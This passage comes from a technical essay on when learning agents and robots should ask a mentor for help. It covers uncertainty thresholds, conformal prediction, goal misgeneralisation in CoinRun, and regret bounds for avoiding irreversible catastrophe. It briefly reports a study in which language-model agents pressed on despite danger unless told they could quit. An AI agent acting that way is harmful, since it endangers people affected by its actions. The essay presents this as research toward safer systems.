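| 0.5 | 4 | 98 | 114 | 4,228 | 428 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 10 | 18 | 12,036 | 636 |
| Never asks | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 1,000 |

Near a stairwell, where the penalty for a miss is 1,000, the best of these thresholds is 0.2, even though 390 of the 409 queries are unnecessary. If the worst that can happen is a scratched wheel, the robot should use 0.5 and accept four misses, although the alarm is equally accurate in both cases.

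With 114 calls, the alarm set at 0.5 catches 16 of the 20 dangers, while a robot calling at random would catch about 2. Any detector worth installing should beat random asking by a clear margin, but several well-regarded ones don't.

### Doubt, disagreement and distance

A trained policy usually gives each available action a probability. The simplest rule is for the agent to ask when the highest probability is too low. Another is to ask when the *entropy* of the probabilities, H(p) = −Σ p log p, is too high. Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability and largest when the probability is spread evenly.

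An even split, though, may mean either that two corridors are equally good or that the robot has never seen a junction like this one. An *ensemble*, a group of networks like the four in ReQueST's reward model, helps distinguish these cases. Their predictions tend to agree where there was plenty of training data and may differ elsewhere. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that takes less compute to train. It runs one network many times, switching off a random selection of its units on each pass.

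Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, use dropout to split an agent's uncertainty into two parts. If pᵢ is the set of action probabilities from pass i, and p̄ is the average over all passes, then

H(p̄) = average of H(pᵢ) + average of Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / p̄).

The first part is the doubt within each pass, and the second is the disagreement between passes. If two passes both give left and right a probability of 0.5, the total is log 2, or about 0.69, and all of it is doubt. If one pass is certain of left and the other is certain of right, the total is also 0.69, but all of it is disagreement.

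The agent asks for help when its total uncertainty is high, whatever the cause, because an outside adviser may be able to resolve an ambiguity that more training would not. For example, an agent choosing between two corridors may benefit from asking a porter who can see round the corner. If the corridors are equally good, asking doesn't help.

Other rules ignore the agent's choice of action and measure how far its situation is from familiar ones. Deep SVDD trains a network to map familiar observations close to a single point, and treats anything mapped far from it as unfamiliar. A simpler kind of rule, which comes with a proof, measures the distance to the nearest state the agent already knows. But unfamiliar things are often harmless. For example, a new poster on the wall may change the camera image much more than a dangerous film of water on the floor.

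### Predicting trouble

An agent can also learn to predict failure directly. SafeDAgger, which Jiakai Zhang and Kyunghyun Cho introduced in 2016, adds a second network to DAgger to predict whether the learner's next action will differ from the mentor's by more than a set amount. If so, the mentor takes over, and only those states go into the new training data. The mentor labels fewer states than in ordinary DAgger, but a harmless disagreement can count as much as a dangerous one.

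In ThriftyDAgger, which Ryan Hoque and colleagues introduced in 2021, the robot asks for help when the models in an ensemble disagree about the next action, or when a separate network estimates that the chance of completing the task is too low. The designers choose the share of steps on which a person should help, and the algorithm sets its thresholds to match. This limits how much of the porter's time the robot uses, but the budget then determines how much risk the robot takes. If 10 per cent of its situations are dangerous and it may ask about only 5 per cent, it will fail to ask in at least half of the dangerous ones. UniIntervene, the learned monitor for robot training described earlier, continues this line of work by predicting when a robot is stuck.

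Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, train a classifier to predict only whether the agent can still get back to where it started. Their method, PAINT, is meant for accidents such as a robot arm pushing an object off a table. When the estimated chance of getting back drops below 0.5, the agent stops and requests a reset.

A person has to label states for the classifier, but not many. Once the agent is stuck, it stays stuck until somebody resets it, so the person can find where it got stuck by checking the midpoint of a recording, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This takes about 10 labels for a recording of 1,000 steps, and about 20 for a million.

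PAINT also teaches the agent to avoid getting stuck. It gives any action that leads to an irreversible state the value

(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ),

where R_min is the worst reward in the environment, ε is an extra penalty and γ is the discount per step. With R_min = 0, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the value is −10, as if the agent received slightly less than the worst reward for ever. On difficult object-handling tasks, PAINT needed only about 100 interventions in 3 million steps of training. That is one every 30,000 steps, and up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods needed.

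This robot calls for help only after it has got stuck, which is a problem in the hospital. Xie and colleagues accept that an agent will inevitably enter some irreversible states while it explores, meaning states where a person can undo the damage but the agent can't. That is acceptable when the robot drops a cup, but not when it falls on a nurse. The threshold of 0.5 also gives missed and needless requests equal weight. Designers could apply the classifier to the expected next state, with a much stricter threshold, but the robot would then need to predict accurately where the ramp leads.

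### Acting when only one option is left

With rules of this kind, designers have to guess what threshold is strict enough. *Conformal prediction* sets the threshold from examples and comes with a guarantee. KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, applied it to robots that plan with a language model. The model proposes several next steps and gives each one a probability. The robot discards the steps that fall below the threshold, acts if exactly one is left, and otherwise asks a person to choose.

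To decide what counts as implausible, the designers:

1. collect n example tasks and have a person mark the right step in each;
2. score each example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right step;
3. sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the error rate they will accept;
4. call this score q, and in new tasks keep every step with a probability of at least 1 − q.

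With 99 examples and ε = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. Suppose q is 0.8. The robot then keeps every step with a probability of at least 0.2. The porter tells it to take the linen to the ward, but there are two wards. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the robot keeps both and asks which one the porter meant. If it gives the first ward 0.85, only that ward is left and the robot goes there.

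The guarantee follows from ranking the new task's score among the 99 old ones. If the new task comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions. It therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest old score, in which case the robot has kept the right step. The model's probabilities don't need to be accurate, but if they are poor, the robot keeps more options and asks more often.

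But 90 per cent is an average over all tasks, including those where the robot asks. If it asks for help on 80 per cent of tasks, all the errors could be among the other 20 per cent, and it would be wrong on half of the tasks it does alone. Allowing only one error in 1,000 takes at least 999 examples, because with fewer the method can't discard any options. The guarantee also fails if the new tasks differ from the examples, such as when the threshold was calibrated in a dry month and the ramps are now wet.

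### What a language model's confidence is worth

A language model is *calibrated* if the answers it gives a probability of 80 per cent are right 80 per cent of the time. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2025) concludes that models are well calibrated after their initial training on text, but lose this calibration in the further training that turns them into chatbots. The chatbots' probabilities still help to predict which answers are correct.

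How much overconfidence matters depends on the rule the agent uses to decide when to ask. Suppose a chatbot gives a probability of 99 per cent to answers that are right 90 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent to answers that are right 60 per cent of the time. An agent that used these numbers in the value-of-information calculation would ask far too rarely. Designers with some labelled examples could instead tell it to ask whenever the probability is below 97 per cent. This kind of threshold works as long as the answers that are more likely to be right generally get higher probabilities, even if the probabilities themselves are wrong.

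Multiple-choice questions are a limited test, because somebody has already listed the possible answers. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) studied language-model agents that take actions. These agents had no obvious mentor, so the researchers let them quit instead. By default, the agents tended to carry on despite danger. Telling them that they could quit, and should if they couldn't rule out negative consequences, raised the average safety score by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The agents apparently could recognise some of the risks but didn't act on them until told to, which would be good news for designers, since an instruction is easy to add.

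### Asking a language model for help

A language model can also be the oracle. In ASK, the method from *When to ASK*, a small trained policy queries a language model when the policy's total uncertainty is above a threshold. The query gives the agent's position, its surroundings and the action the policy would take. If the language model returns a valid action, the agent takes that action instead.

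Monteiro and colleagues tested ASK on FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. On new maps of the same size as the training maps, ASK didn't help. The policy alone had an average reward of 0.79 on 8×8 maps, and most language models left this unchanged. A model with 3 billion parameters lowered it to 0.71, apparently because it overrode the policy more often.

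ASK did much better on smaller maps. A policy trained on 8×8 maps scored zero on 4×4 maps, but it scored 0.95 with help from either of the two largest language models. However, the agent queried the language model on every step of these games, so the asking rule didn't single out the steps where help was needed. Asking on every step may well be right when the whole map is unfamiliar, but an agent that always asks doesn't need a detector. The result is therefore stronger evidence of the language model's skill at the game than of the agent's ability to recognise when it needs help.

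A follow-up paper, *ASK in the Dark* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026), used games where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In one game, FourRooms, the original ASK queried a language model on about 32 per cent of steps, but the model almost never suggested a different action because the queries gave it too little information to do so. The new version, ASK+, added a map of what the agent had seen so far, a record of its recent moves and a little room for the model to reason. With the smaller of two models, the agent found the goal in 70 per cent of games, compared with 53 per cent for the policy alone. It asked on only 20 per cent of steps, and the model changed its action on about 2 per cent.

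The best threshold varied from game to game. In FourRooms and another navigation game, asking very often made the results worse because the language model navigated worse than the policy. In a card game, asking more often helped. A good asking rule therefore has to account for both the agent's own doubt and the possibility that the oracle is even less reliable.

Monteiro and colleagues also tried ASK+ with policies that had not finished training. In FourRooms with the smaller model, the weakest policy asked on 55 per cent of steps, compared with 20 per cent for the fully trained policy. They take this as a sign that the uncertainty signal identifies bad policies. It probably does to some extent, but the comparison is harder to interpret because they used a different threshold for each policy.

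### The coin in the middle of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end, so agents learn to go right. If testers then put the coin somewhere else, the agent jumps over it and carries on to the wall. In this failure, called *goal misgeneralisation*, the agent has learned a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a similar failure in a game called Maze, where an agent trained with cheese in the upper right corner keeps going to that corner when the cheese is elsewhere.

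*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) tested whether an agent could avoid goal misgeneralization in CoinRun by asking for help. Whenever the agent asked, a mentor supplied an action. The mentor was a second agent, trained on levels where the coin had moved. The paper compared five rules for when to ask, all based on the first agent's action probabilities, and tested each on 1,000 levels. All five did better than never asking, and they did not differ significantly from one another.

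But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there, and rarely when it came to the coin. The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, hoping it would detect a coin in an unusual place. Using the game's images, Deep SVDD barely improved on the five rules. It did better using the agent's internal representation of those images, though the queries it triggered showed no connection with the coin.

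An agent that asked at random, with a fixed probability on each step, did significantly better than all five rules and about as well as Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the random agent did well because it asked early in the level, while the mentor could still lead it to the coin.

The researchers trained two asking rules directly on the test levels, which designers normally couldn't do, to find out how much better such a rule could be. The first took the game's images as input. With it, the agent asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second took only the agent's internal representation as input, and with it the agent asked 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 per cent without it. This second rule had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. Both rules did far better than any of the earlier methods,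 and better than the mentor playing alone.

The ledges suggest why the agent's own uncertainty helped so little. During training, the agent could earn every reward by going right, so it didn't need to represent the coin. If it doesn't represent the coin, a rule that uses only its representation can't detect that the coin has moved.

### A rule that only watches the clock

A follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026) tested agents in both CoinRun and Maze. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes the CoinRun results. This time, once the agent had asked, the mentor kept control for the rest of the level. The baseline was an agent that decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand over control. An ensemble and two versions of Deep SVDD did no better than this baseline. The two best rules were to ask when the highest action probability was low, and to ask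 with a fixed probability q on every step (a rule called Heuristic).

Heuristic does not depend on what the agent sees, but the agent is more likely to have asked the longer it plays. If q is the chance of asking at each step, the chance that it has asked by step t is 1 − (1 − q)^t. With q at 1 per cent, an agent that finds the coin in 20 steps has an 18 per cent chance of having asked, while an agent still at the wall after 300 steps has a 95 per cent chance. The rule therefore calls the mentor in most failed runs but does not in most successful ones.

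This is almost the same rule that did so well in the first study, but it works for a different reason. There, the mentor supplied one action at a time, so an agent that asked early could get to the coin sooner. In the follow-up, the agent can still succeed if it asks late, because the mentor can go back for the coin. Plaut says that the rule works only because going to the wall is harmless, and that an agent pursuing a harmful goal is more worrying. If a hospital robot using Heuristic is 20 steps from the stairwell and heading straight for it, the robot has an 18 per cent chance of calling the porter in time.

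The elaborate detectors also failed outside CoinRun. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot arms. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random was among the strong methods. Rules based on action probabilities and similar measures of confidence significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments.

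They also proposed a way to choose a threshold before the agent has ever met its expert, by simulating their interaction on the training tasks. The trained agent plays the expert, and a weaker version, trained on fewer tasks, plays the agent that needs help. Designers can then pick the threshold that works best in the simulation. Methods that used this approach collectively beat the others in 14 of the 19 environments. However, the designers must know roughly how badly the real agent will do in its new surroundings, and they may be able to learn this only by letting it fail there.

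Danesh and colleagues then tested what limited the methods. Choosing thresholds with perfect knowledge of the test conditions made little difference in most environments. Replacing the simple rules with neural networks trained on the test environment improved results substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. Better thresholds therefore probably won't make up for a poor signal.

### When no alarm sounds

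An agent is most dangerous when it is wrong and every uncertainty signal is low. *ASK in the Dark* gives the example of a door that has moved since training. The scene still looks familiar to the agent, so it confidently follows its old policy and fails. Plaut describes a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty worktop and now finds a vase there. The robot can't tell from its training whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. The networks in an ensemble may all have learned to ignore everything except the mugs, and would then agree on an action that breaks the vase.

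Designers can reduce such errors by training in more varied conditions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coin at random within the last 20 per cent of each CoinRun level was enough to make the agent go for the coin wherever it was in the test levels. This is an easy fix for a designer who knows that coins might move. The hospital's designers would have to think of wet floors, and Plaut argues that nobody can cover every situation an agent will meet in the real world.

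The agent can also keep learning after training. *CoinRun* (2023) presents an agent called ACE that kept learning on levels where the coin had moved and, without any reward information there, learned to go for the coin. But it had to spend time in the new levels first, which may not be safe outside a video game, such as in a hospital.

Another option is to give the asking rule the raw observations as well as the agent's internal signals. In the experiments by Danesh and colleagues, adding the raw observations improved rules trained on the test environment in 15 of 19 environments. The porter could help to train such a rule by labelling camera images that include wet floors, so that the rule detects water even if the robot's driving policy doesn't.

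An agent that asks at random doesn't need to foresee its mistakes, because the queries don't depend on its confidence. If the robot keeps making the same mistake and asks the porter about a random 2 per cent of its decisions, there is a 95 per cent chance that it will ask about the mistake within 150 repetitions. This is a reasonable way to discover that the robot has been blocking a fire door, but it works poorly for a mistake that can do harm the first time, such as driving up a wet ramp, because there is only a 2 per cent chance that the robot asks before the first attempt.

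## How many queries does a learner need to avoid catastrophe with a guarantee?

A detector that usually works can still miss a dangerous wet ramp, so theorists have looked for rules about when to ask that come with a proof. The proof must bound both the harm the agent does when it acts alone and the number of times it asks. Either bound is easy to meet without the other, because the robot could ask the porter at every step and be as safe as the porter, or it could never ask.

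*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives an early definition that covers both. Its learner, called KWIK after the title, receives one input at a time and must either predict the output or say "I don't know". An adversary picks the inputs and the correct rule, which must belong to a set H of candidate rules that the learner knows. A run fails if any prediction is more than ε from the truth, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. When the learner says "I don't know", it sees the answer, possibly with some noise. The number of times it does this must stay below a fixed bound, however long the run lasts.

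Suppose a robot's energy use on a stretch of floor is a weighted sum of three features it can measure, but it doesn't know the weights. It has used 3 units on a stretch with features (1, 1, 1) and 1 unit on a stretch with features (1, 0, 0), so it can deduce that a stretch with features (0, 1, 1) takes 2 units. It can't work out the figure for (0, 0, 1), so it outputs "I don't know". With three features and no noise, it never needs to do this more than three times. A learner that picked plausible weights instead would have an answer for every stretch, but could keep taking a poor route without finding out.

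Li and colleagues give two general methods for noise-free problems. The learner can memorise answers, which takes one admission for each possible input. Or it can keep a list of the rules that fit everything so far and predict only when they all agree, much as SABRE does with its region of disagreement. Each admission eliminates at least one rule, so the learner makes at most |H| − 1 admissions, where |H| is the number of rules it starts with.

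The second method can require the learner to say "I don't know" far fewer times. In one example, a bar has one patron who starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron is there to prevent it. The owner wants to predict whether a given group will fight. With 20 patrons there are over a million possible groups, but only 380 ways to choose the instigator and the peacemaker, so the owner needs to say "I don't know" at most 379 times. The number can be small even when there are infinitely many possible inputs. For example, a learner can predict its distance from a hidden point from anywhere on a map after saying "I don't know" three times.

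The learner needs more queries when outcomes are random. To estimate the probability of an event to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, it needs ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) rollouts. That is about 18,400 for an error of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, and a robot might need a separate estimate for every ramp.

Forbidding mistakes can also force a learner to ask for help far more often. Suppose a ramp is safe only if certain yes-or-no conditions hold, such as a dry floor and a working light, and the robot doesn't know which of n conditions matter. A learner that is allowed mistakes can answer "unsafe" whenever it is in doubt, and if somebody corrects it each time, it will be wrong at most n + 1 times. A KWIK learner may have to admit that it doesn't know on the order of 2^(n/2) times. With 40 conditions, that is about a million admissions, compared with at most 41 mistakes. Those mistakes would all be refusals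 to use a safe ramp, which most hospitals would accept. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison's *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* uses a framework between these two, combining KWIK with a limit on mistakes, for agents that learn partly from a teacher.

Li and colleagues were studying exploration, and their agents usually respond to "I don't know" by trying the unknown option. In the energy example, the robot would provisionally assume that the unknown stretch takes no energy to cross and try it. That is sensible when the robot risks only wasting energy, but a robot that could fall down a stairwell needs to respond to "I don't know" by asking someone.

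### A product of a million chances

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, designed a model for this case. At step t the agent is in state s and takes action a. The number μ_t(s, a), between 0 and 1, is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product

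μ_1(s_1, a_1) × μ_2(s_2, a_2) × … × μ_T(s_T, a_T).

The agent never observes these numbers. In practice, we can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was, and an agent that learned from catastrophes would learn too late. The agent here instead learns only from the actions its mentor shows it.

Regret here is the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the agent's, with both products taken over the states the agent visits. If the porter's actions would give a 99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and the robot's give 95 per cent, the regret is ln(0.99 / 0.95), or about 0.04. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to approach zero as T grows, which they call *subconstant* regret. This is much stricter than the usual sublinear standard. Suppose the robot runs for a million steps and on each one is 0.1 percentage points more likely than the porter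 to cause a catastrophe. Its added risk totals 1,000, so a catastrophe is practically certain. The sublinear standard can still allow this, because a total that grows as the square root of T is sublinear, and 1,000 is the square root of a million.

Total harm can be lower in a longer run, even though harm only accumulates during each run. Designers choose the agent's settings for a planned T, and an agent with a longer run ahead of it has to be more careful from the start.

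### Copying an answer from nearby

The robot will never see exactly the same state twice, so it has to apply old answers to new states. Plaut and colleagues assume that this is reasonably safe when the states are close together. They call the assumption *local generalisation*. If m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, then for some constant L and any two states s and s′,

|μ_t(s, m(s)) − μ_t(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × ‖s − s′‖.

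The first term is the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent does what the mentor would do here. The second is the chance if it does here what the mentor would do in s′. The right-hand side is L times the distance between the states. If L is 0.02 per degree of slope, a robot that copies the mentor's answer from a ramp half a degree less steep adds at most 0.01 to its risk. In the paper's X-ray example, if a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot, an otherwise similar 3.1 mm spot is probably safe to ignore too.

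Plaut and colleagues prove that without the assumption of local generalisation the task is impossible, even when the mentor follows a simple kind of policy. An agent that asks less and less often will sometimes choose wrongly, and without the assumption nothing limits the harm from one wrong choice.

Local generalisation isn't enough either. For example, a robot might work in a corridor with 100,000 sections. In each one, either the left or the right side is safe, and knowing which side is safe in one section doesn't help the robot in the others. The wrong side carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 400,000 per visit. The robot visits a million random spots and asks the porter 10,000 times. It never asks about at least 90 per cent of the sections, so it has to guess in those and is wrong about half the time. Its 450,000 or so wrong choices add up to a risk of about 1.1, which leaves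 it roughly a one in three chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the porter would have faced no risk.

The general theorem uses the same construction. If Q is the expected number of queries, the worst-case regret is at least of the order of

L × √(T / (Q + 1)).

When Q grows more slowly than T, this grows without limit. So if the mentor can be arbitrarily complex, then in the worst case any agent whose query rate falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor never would.

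The corridor is hard because the porter's policy consists of 100,000 unrelated facts. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the mentor's policy to come from a class that a learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. One measure of how hard a class is to learn is its *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. The class of rules "go up if the slope is below some limit" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule accepts a steep ramp and rejects a gentler one.

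An adversary can still defeat a learner of these rules by always presenting a slope between the steepest one approved and the gentlest one refused. The *Littlestone dimension* measures how many mistakes such an adversary can force, and it is infinite for these rules. The theorems therefore assume either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension and an environment in which no set of states is more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under some fixed reference distribution. The second condition prevents the environment from choosing slopes so precisely.

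### Making mistakes rare, then making them cheap

In their 2026 journal paper *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues build their algorithm from three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another.

The first starts with a learner that does well when it sees the mentor's action after every step. The new learner queries at each of the T steps with probability k/T, so it makes k queries on average, and it learns only from the steps where it queries. Those steps are a random sample, so it makes about T/k times as many mistakes in the whole run as in the sample. For example, with a million steps, 31,600 random queries and 10 mistakes in the sample, it makes about 316 mistakes in total. If the class has VC dimension d, the bound is on the order of (T/k) × (d log k + 1/σ).

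Those mistakes are rare, but any of them could be fatal. The second reduction limits the risk from each one. The learner proposes an action, and the agent finds the nearest recorded state in which the mentor chose that action. If that state is more than ε from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the action, and local generalisation keeps the added risk to at most Lε.

Suppose the porter has taken a 4-degree ramp and refused a 12-degree one, and ε is 2 degrees. The robot reaches a 10.5-degree ramp and proposes going up. The recorded ramp closest in slope differs by 1.5 degrees, but the porter refused it. The closest ramp the porter took differs by 6.5 degrees, which is more than ε, so the robot asks. It would go up a 5-degree ramp without asking.

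The full algorithm for two actions works as follows.

1. Every candidate policy starts with the same weight. At each step, the agent draws an action at random, with probabilities given by the weights of the policies that recommend it.
2. It finds the nearest recorded state in which the mentor chose that action.
3. If the distance is more than ε, or there is no such state, the agent asks, takes the mentor's action and records the state.
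4. Otherwise it takes the action it drew.
5. On every step, it also queries with probability k/T in order to learn. It multiplies the weight of each policy that disagrees with the mentor by about 0.37, then rescales all the weights.

In a familiar state, the agent takes its own action even if a random query has just shown that the mentor would act differently. The proof doesn't require the agent to follow the mentor's answer, though an engineer would presumably make it do so.

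Plaut and colleagues set k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)), where n is the number of dimensions of the state space. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner then makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes, and each adds a risk of at most T^(−2/(2n+2)). The total risk is therefore at most about T^(−1/(2n+2)), which goes to zero as T grows.

### From staying safe to doing well

A robot can avoid the stairwell by never leaving its charging point, but then it makes no deliveries. The third reduction shows that the same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as its mentor.

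The argument relies on the agent never observing μ. The agent's behaviour therefore can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, so the guarantee has to hold for every definition that satisfies local generalisation. One of those definitions might treat staying at the charging point as the catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues choose μ to represent the chance of moving into particular sets of states, and use this to show that the agent tends to end up in the same kinds of states as the mentor.

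The regret has two parts. *State-based regret* is the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would be, assuming the mentor chose the actions in both sets of states. *Action-based regret* is the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the states the agent reaches. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, nearly all the loss is state-based, and the total regret is T − 1.

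The reward regret is at most (T + 1) times the total added risk, because one departure from the mentor's path can cost up to one unit of reward on every later step. Both the regret and the number of queries therefore grow as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

again ignoring constants and logarithms. The exponent is always below 1, so both are sublinear. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for agents with infinitely many possible states, irreversible errors and no resets.

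### What sublinear means at a million steps

The table gives the leading terms for a run of a million steps.

| Dimensions of the state space | Exponent | Queries | Share of steps with a query | Bound on total added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 3.2% | 0.03 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 11/12 | 316,000 | 32% | 0.32 |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 53% | 0.53 |
| 100 | 201/202 | 934,000 | 93% | 0.93 |

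The last two columns match because both are T^(−1/(2n+2)). With ten dimensions, the porter answers on more than half of all steps, and the theorem's bound on the added risk is still about 0.53, ignoring constants. A hospital would get very little assurance from that much supervision.

The query rate falls slowly as the planned run gets longer. A rate of 1 per cent requires a planned run of 10^(4n+4) steps, where n is the number of dimensions. A robot making ten decisions a second would need about 116 days in one dimension, 3,200 years in two, and 3 × 10^35 years in ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large.

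With ten dimensions at these settings, the algorithm makes a random query with probability k/T, or 53 per cent, on every step. Worst-case bounds are often pessimistic, and a robot that stays in a few corridors may meet fewer unfamiliar states than the theorem allows for, but it would still make random queries at this rate. Designers could lower k, but the bound on mistakes would rise in proportion.

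Sublinear query growth is therefore a poor test of whether a system is acceptable, because the rate of asking may not become tolerable within the life of the robot or hospital. It still matters for the theory that the rate eventually falls to zero, since an agent that must ask at a constant rate never becomes self-sufficient.

The bounds have improved. In the 2025 paper, the number of queries grew as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), or about 100,000 in a million steps with one dimension and 720,000 with ten. The newer general bounds also allow better settings. Substituting k = T^(2n/(2n+1)) and ε = T^(−2/(2n+1)) gives an exponent of 2n/(2n+1) for both queries and regret. That lowers the number of queries to about 10,000 with one dimension, but only to about 518,000 with ten.

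The difficulty comes from having to cover the space. If the agent needs an answer within ε of every point in an n-dimensional space, the number of answers grows as 1/ε^n. When ε is a tenth of the width of the space, the agent needs roughly 10 answers in one dimension and 10 billion in ten. Plaut and colleagues note that in 2012 Ortner and Ryabko found a regret bound with the same exponent, (2n+1)/(2n+2), for agents that can recover from every error. So with a mentor available, irreversibility may be less of an obstacle than dimension.

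None of this proves that a learner needs so many queries when the mentor's policy is learnable, because the lower bound from the corridor applies to mentors of unlimited complexity. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent an initial set of recordings, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking. A few weeks of recordings of the porter's ordinary driving might make many of the robot's queries unnecessary.

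### What the hospital would have to supply

The proof requires the mentor to follow one fixed policy from a class the designers know, which is demanding for a person. A porter who takes a ramp in the morning but refuses it when tired doesn't follow a fixed policy in this sense, and neither do two porters who disagree. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, perhaps nobody should build the system.

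The guarantee also requires the robot to observe everything that affects the porter's answers. If the porter avoids wet ramps but the robot records only slope, the same slope gets different answers on different days. Adding a moisture reading fixes this, but it raises n from 1 to 2 and roughly triples the number of queries in the table. A designer who includes every feature that might matter will need too many queries for the guarantee to be useful.

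The agent must also be able to find the nearest relevant recorded state, using a distance that reflects danger, though it doesn't need to know L or how the states are encoded. Two positions a centimetre apart at the top of a stairwell should count as far apart if one of them is over the edge. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. The detectors in the CoinRun experiments often did no better than asking at random, so this seems the weakest point in applying the theorem.

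The mentor's answer also has to arrive before the agent acts. At ten decisions a second, a million steps take about 28 hours, and 32,000 queries over that time average about one every three seconds. The model leaves out the delay in answering, the mentor's time and the agent's need for a fallback action while it waits.

Computation is another obstacle. The 2025 algorithm replaces the class of policies with a finite set of approximations and keeps a weight for each. For a million steps, one dimension and a VC dimension of 3, the bound on the set's size is about 7 × 10^16. Plaut and colleagues say the newer algorithm isn't ready for practical use either, and they hope existing techniques can avoid listing the policies.

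### Asking for rollouts in a finite world

The algorithm in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, which asks for rollouts instead of single actions, seems to need far less help. Over T steps in a large class of environments with irreversible errors, its active regret (the paper's term) is of order √T, and it requests only about log T steps of rollout. Ignoring constants, a million steps would mean a regret of 1,000 and about 14 steps of rollout. It also outperformed two standard exploration algorithms, R-Max and UCRL, in small grid worlds.

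The comparison with 32,000 queries is misleading, partly because of those constants. The bounds include a quantity γ* that depends on the environment and roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. According to Plaut and colleagues, γ* makes both the regret and the number of rollouts linear in T in the worst case. If a bound has the form C × ln T and C is 100,000, it allows more than a million rollout steps in a million-step run. Plaut and colleagues' own bounds have no such term, so they hold however bad an action is.

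Like Kosoy's delegating agent, the rollout algorithm also assumes a finite number of states, and its regret bound grows in proportion to that number. Given enough time, an agent in a finite world can ask about every state, like the KWIK learner that memorises its answers. This is reasonable for a grid with 100 squares, but not for a robot that describes its situation with ten features, each with ten possible values, which gives 10 billion states.

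Plaut and colleagues' method requires a porter who knows what to do at the ramp. The rollout algorithm instead requires someone or something that can carry out any policy the learner specifies and report what happened, without causing the harm the learner is trying to avoid. An accurate simulator could do that, including for routes the porter never takes. Without a simulator, somebody has to try the policy on the real ramp and risk that harm.

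## What can be proved when a mentor takes control for whole stretches?

The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues copies a mentor one action at a time. If the porter enters a basement tunnel, the robot learns to enter it too, asks again inside, and eventually gets wherever the porter was going, without needing to know why the porter goes there. An agent that picks actions by predicted reward can't learn this way, because it won't enter the tunnel until it expects reward at the other end.

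Suppose the robot earns nothing for its first 20 steps in the tunnel and 1 per step after that, while staying upstairs earns 0.5 per step. The robot believes the tunnel is a dead end. Its designers let the porter choose a random 1 per cent of its actions, but if the porter steers it into the tunnel, the robot turns round as soon as it regains control. It will see the far end only if the porter is in control for 20 steps in a row, which has a probability of 10^−40 on each attempt. If the porter instead takes over on one step in 2,000 and keeps control for 20 steps each time, it controls about the same share of the steps, but the robot sees the whole route in a single rollout from the entrance.

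The required rollout length depends on how far ahead the agent plans. With a discount of γ per step, rewards more than n steps away carry a share γ^n of the total weight. With γ = 0.99, the tunnel is worth 0.99^20, or about 0.82, which is more than 0.5. With γ = 0.9, it is worth only about 0.12, so the robot loses nothing by ignoring it. A common measure of the planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps in the first case and 10 in the second.

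### Actions the advisor might take

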